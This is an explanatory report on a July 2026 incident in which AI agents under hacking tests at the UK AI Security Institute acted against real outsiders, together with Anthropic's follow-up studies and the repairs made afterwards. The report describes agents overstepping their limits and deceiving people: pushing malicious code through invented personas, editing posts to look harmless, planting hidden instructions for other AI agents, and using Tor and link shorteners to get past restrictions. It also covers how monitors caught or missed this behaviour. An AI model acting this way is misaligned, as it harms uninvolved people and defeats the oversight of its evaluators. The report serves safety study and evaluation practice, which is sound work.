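Contracts, enclaves and download limits restrict what people can learn or take away, but they don't restrict the model being tested, which can itself cause harm if it works as an agent. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages and send messages, often for hours without a person choosing each step. If the test machine is connected to the internet, the agent can reach people who don't know about the test. This happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability.

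### An open connection, on purpose

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for its hacking exercises. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that each agent worked inside a virtual machine that cut it off from the institute's other systems. A security team also watched for unusual traffic across the institute's network.

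AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it too. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, as its agreements with the developers allowed. It had no monitor built to follow the runs in real time. AISI doesn't describe this as deliberate, and it looks more like an oversight.

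The virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, but the open connection left everyone else exposed to them. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had told to break into computers had the least restricted access to the outside world.

The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough, though its own research had given it reasons to. In April, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in a sandbox on its research platform, had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The cheating it reported on 21 July was another reason, and two days later it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents.

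### 25 to 28 July

On the morning of 28 July, the security team's monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also shut off internal access to the most capable models.

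An hour is a good response time, but the alert came about three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The alert was also partly due to luck, because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, and an agent that kept to ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

After reviewing all 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

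| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into the open-source project and used invented people to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to leave hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

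The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected some of the code was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says a few actions had a limited effect and harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's separate virtual machines couldn't keep the agents apart once they could all use the same public website, whereas NDIF can keep its users' experiments apart because they run on servers it controls.

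This contact between runs makes the table harder to interpret. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 21% of its runs, but some of those runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier agent had left something to find. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without an incident with probability

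$$\left(1 - \frac{9}{43}\right)^{9} \approx 0.12$$

So a clean record over nine runs would not be very surprising even from a model as reckless as Mythos 5.

### What the agents understood

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent did all this to finish its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It also had no instructions to leave outsiders alone, because these hadn't clearly been necessary with earlier models. The task was hard, and AISI made it harder in a number of runs by misconfiguring the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. The misconfigured prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed.

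The institute's early analysis gave mixed results, and the institute could not say when the agent recognised that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed the people it contacted were part of a fictional exercise.

Better evidence comes from four other incidents, which Anthropic assessed in a September publication. In each, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside contractor. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

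Anthropic's researchers reran the model from several points in that record, changing the evidence it saw each time. When they gave it clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the run. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

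Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The finding can't establish what happened at AISI, where internet access was intentional, but it weakens the excuse that Mythos 5 thought it was playing a game. The AISI case also looks worse because AISI found attempts to hide evidence and coordinate with other agents, while Anthropic found neither in its four incidents.

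On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of why the model had acted as it did, Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI in a post (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

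The disagreement affects how tightly evaluators should contain newer models. In one of Anthropic's September simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If training explains the drop, the newer models are somewhat safer to test, but if they did better because they recognized that they were being tested, evaluators should contain them as tightly as Mythos 5.

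Recognising a simulation can also make models behave worse. When Anthropic replayed the software repository incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have refrained from harming real people, or they might have convinced themselves that the real internet was simulated too, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

### Two months of repairs

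AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had finished the first phase of repairs and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. The changes follow the plan in its August report:

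| Layer | In July 2026 | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by default in cyber tests | Staff must justify it each time, and finer controls limit it |
| Monitoring | General network security, with transcripts reviewed afterwards | A monitor follows each run and can flag or block actions |
| Test design | Relied partly on the model staying within its task | Assumes that the model may not, and limits the damage in advance |
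| Task checks | Missed prompts that made the challenge look unsolvable | Extra checks that the intended solution works |
| Developers' cyber classifiers | Off | None promised |

The institute had to test without classifiers to measure what a model can do without them, but their absence probably contributed to the incident. Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three. An evaluator that turns classifiers off has to replace that protection itself.

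Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting a problem after the event would not be enough, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported. But a live monitor can also fail, depending on what it reads. Anthropic tried several kinds of monitor on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which checks a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody could get hurt. AISI's July alert came from network traffic, which the model's claims could not affect.

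As of 1 October, AISI had completed only a first phase of the work and resumed only "most" evaluation activity. In August it had also promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a search is worth doing but easy to get wrong. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

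The institute also planned an independent review by METR. In August the two were still working out its scope, and METR does not appear to have published one since. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in September, but it covers Anthropic's four incidents and not the institute's. For an initial eight weeks, it lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

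### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's later disclosures show that agents overstep in less dramatic ways too. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a token or fee that restricted access to data
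- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of Claude's own web tool

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the real-world effects were minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than in the earlier hacking incidents. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

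Even so, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is stricter than AISI's new rule, which lets staff make a case for a connection, and stricter than Anthropic's own position at the end of August, when it made offline testing the default for cyber evaluations but allowed exceptions. The suspension wouldn't prevent every case of this kind, because some may arise when employees use Claude for ordinary work.

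### What a closed test can't measure

Agents used by criminals will have internet access. An agent tested in a closed range, without that access, can't look up an unfamiliar program or download a tool the testers forgot to supply. It may therefore fail where a real attacker would succeed, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate the danger.

AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism. Evaluators could let agents download only from approved sites, but they would also have to block posts to those sites, because GitHub is a natural place to get hacking tools and was also where the Mythos 5 agent attacked the open-source project. Claude's use of link shorteners suggests that agents will look for ways around such rules too.

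Closed tests are also a poorer guide to what a model would choose to do. In July, AISI saw a model try to manipulate real people in this way for the first time, and no simulation could have provided quite the same evidence. But the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and an evaluator can't justify repeating the incident. AISI's September study of GPT-6 Astra used simulations instead, which are safer but can't show how the model would treat real people.

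Some of the new precautions do not make tests less realistic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm that each challenge has a solution. This improves the measurement, because failure at an impossible task is not evidence of a lack of ability. Anthropic also wants prompts to specify what the model should not access, rather than state that it has no access. In Anthropic's own incidents, that statement was false and may have encouraged the model to treat the real internet as fake.

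Prompts are still a weak barrier. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using short-lived passwords and keys that testers can revoke quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

Other precautions take time. Anthropic wants evaluators to let the model attack its own sandbox under close supervision, ideally at length, before the real test begins. An evaluator with a few weeks before a launch would have to take that time from the evaluation. AISI had already lost about two months of its highest-risk cyber work to the July incident. Anthropic's pause on outside cyber evaluations was shorter and had ended by 31 August, a month before AISI was ready.

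Anthropic's rules also give it a say in how realistic an independent test can be. If an outside evaluator wants internet access for an unreleased model, Anthropic will first work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This is reasonable after the July incident, and a company is entitled to worry about what its model does on someone else's machines.

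A developer can also avoid the problem by not sending the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. It is also unclear whether the July incident influenced OpenAI.
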